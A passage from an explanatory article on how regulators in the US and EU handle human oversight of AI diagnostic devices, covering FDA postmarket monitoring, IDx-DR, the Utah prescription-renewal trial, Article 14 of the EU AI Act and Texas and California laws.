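The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Developers could repeat the original tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for declining performance. Software might do some of this monitoring, but it would need testing too.

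Innolitics strongly favours trading studies before sale for monitoring afterwards, and proposed something similar to an FDA committee in 2024. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a model on one group of patients, often months before launch, and that its cost can bankrupt a company. Monitoring can reveal failures that no earlier study could have predicted. The consultancy's clients would benefit from lower costs before launch, but the argument has some merit, because providers do change their models and a test result can go out of date within months. Lenz is more doubtful that the trade will happen. Existing FDA guidance already allows data collected after sale to answer some questions about a device's effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option.

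Monitoring works best for errors that are common and surface quickly. Suppose one chest-pain patient in 200 has an aortic dissection and independent clinicians review 5% of a device's outputs. On average, they will see one dissection case for every 4,000 chest-pain patients. If the device misses dissections, several patients could die before the sample contains enough cases to reveal the problem. A hospital could do better by checking every patient who is later found to have a dissection, but it would still discover the errors only after patients had been harmed. Relying on monitoring is therefore much easier to defend for a rash than for chest pain.

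Monitoring also requires knowing when the model has changed. Many devices will run on a model from another company, which may update it without telling the device's developer. The FDA suggests that model developers voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, including known weaknesses and commitments to announce updates. Hall Render says that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device's developer would still have to prove that its product is safe. The FDA acknowledges that model developers have little incentive to take part.

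The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. The clearest division is between healthcare providers, who want developers to be accountable for a device's safety, and the US Chamber of Commerce, which wants the FDA to consider any human reviewer when it judges risk.

The Chamber also opposes any presumption that tools for patients are riskier. The FDA is considering whether they are, because patients may be less able to tell when an answer is unreliable. The FDA's concern seems justified for a diagnosis that depends on an examination. Few people with chest pain could compare the pulses in their own arms or know why it mattered. The American Medical Association's policy against autonomous decisions by AI would allow few devices at the autonomous end of the FDA's grid, however good the evidence for a particular device.

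### Systems that already do more than draft

The FDA has allowed one kind of autonomous diagnosis since April 2018, when it authorised IDx-DR. The system screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months, and no clinician has to interpret the images. IDx-DR, which is not a language model, answers one question about one kind of image, and its algorithm does not change with use.

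The developer tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. It correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild retinopathy and 89.5% of those without. If 200 of every 1,000 people screened had the disease, it would miss about 25 of them and refer about 84 others unnecessarily. A hospital would not accept that miss rate for aortic dissection, but it is easier to accept for retinopathy because the disease usually develops over months or years, so the next screening may find what this one missed, and because many people with diabetes would otherwise get no eye examination.

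Regulators have given language models much less freedom. On 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc. Innolitics describes it as a narrow language-model function supervised by clinicians. The model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines the outcome. In a design like this, a model could ask patients about their symptoms and readings in ordinary language, and written rules would use the answers to determine the next step. The triage system ALLMTS, described earlier, divides the work similarly. Such a system can still misinterpret what a patient says, but it can't recommend a treatment outside the protocol.

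The clearance is therefore weak evidence that the FDA would accept a language model's own diagnosis. MedTech Dive reported, some time after August 2026, that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. This is consistent with the clearance only if UpDoc's product was not yet on sale or MedTech Dive doesn't count a model that only conducts the conversation.

Utah has gone further by relaxing its own rules. In January 2026 the state announced a trial in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for common long-term conditions. The trial excludes controlled drugs such as opioids. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before they take effect, and the amount of review then falls in stages.

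This arrangement uses human review to gather evidence, which a permanent sign-off rule does not do. But with only 250 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence, even if the physicians found no errors. That figure also assumes that the physicians notice every error, and they may not if nearly every renewal they see is correct. A wrong renewal is usually less dangerous than a wrong first prescription, because a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug. The main danger is a change since then, such as failing kidneys or a new drug that interacts with the old one, which the patient may not think to mention. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether a system could safely make the original diagnosis.

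### Europe and the American states

In the US, software can escape device regulation because a clinician can review it, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

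Article 14 does not require a clinician to approve each diagnosis. It requires human verification only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An autonomous diagnostic system could therefore comply if trained staff monitored it and could intervene. This flexibility allows oversight to be matched to the risk, but it also leaves developers and hospitals to decide what effective oversight means. Developers must enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness alone did not protect the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial from planted errors.

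The duty did not yet apply to medical devices in late 2026. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2027 for AI in such regulated products, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028.

Some American states require review directly. A Texas law in force since September 2025 lets health practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. The duty is the same for a sore throat as for a suspected arterial dissection, so it doesn't concentrate reviewers' limited time on dangerous cases. The rule is easy to understand and makes someone responsible for every record, but a practitioner could appear to comply with a quick glance.

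California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, is narrower. It bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or reduce care as medically unnecessary. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision. The law does not require the same review when software approves care. A wrong approval can lead to unnecessary treatment, but a wrong refusal can leave a serious illness untreated, so the law requires human review where an error is likely to do more harm. The earlier suggestion that a hospital let a model order an urgent scan, but not an anticoagulant, follows the same principle.
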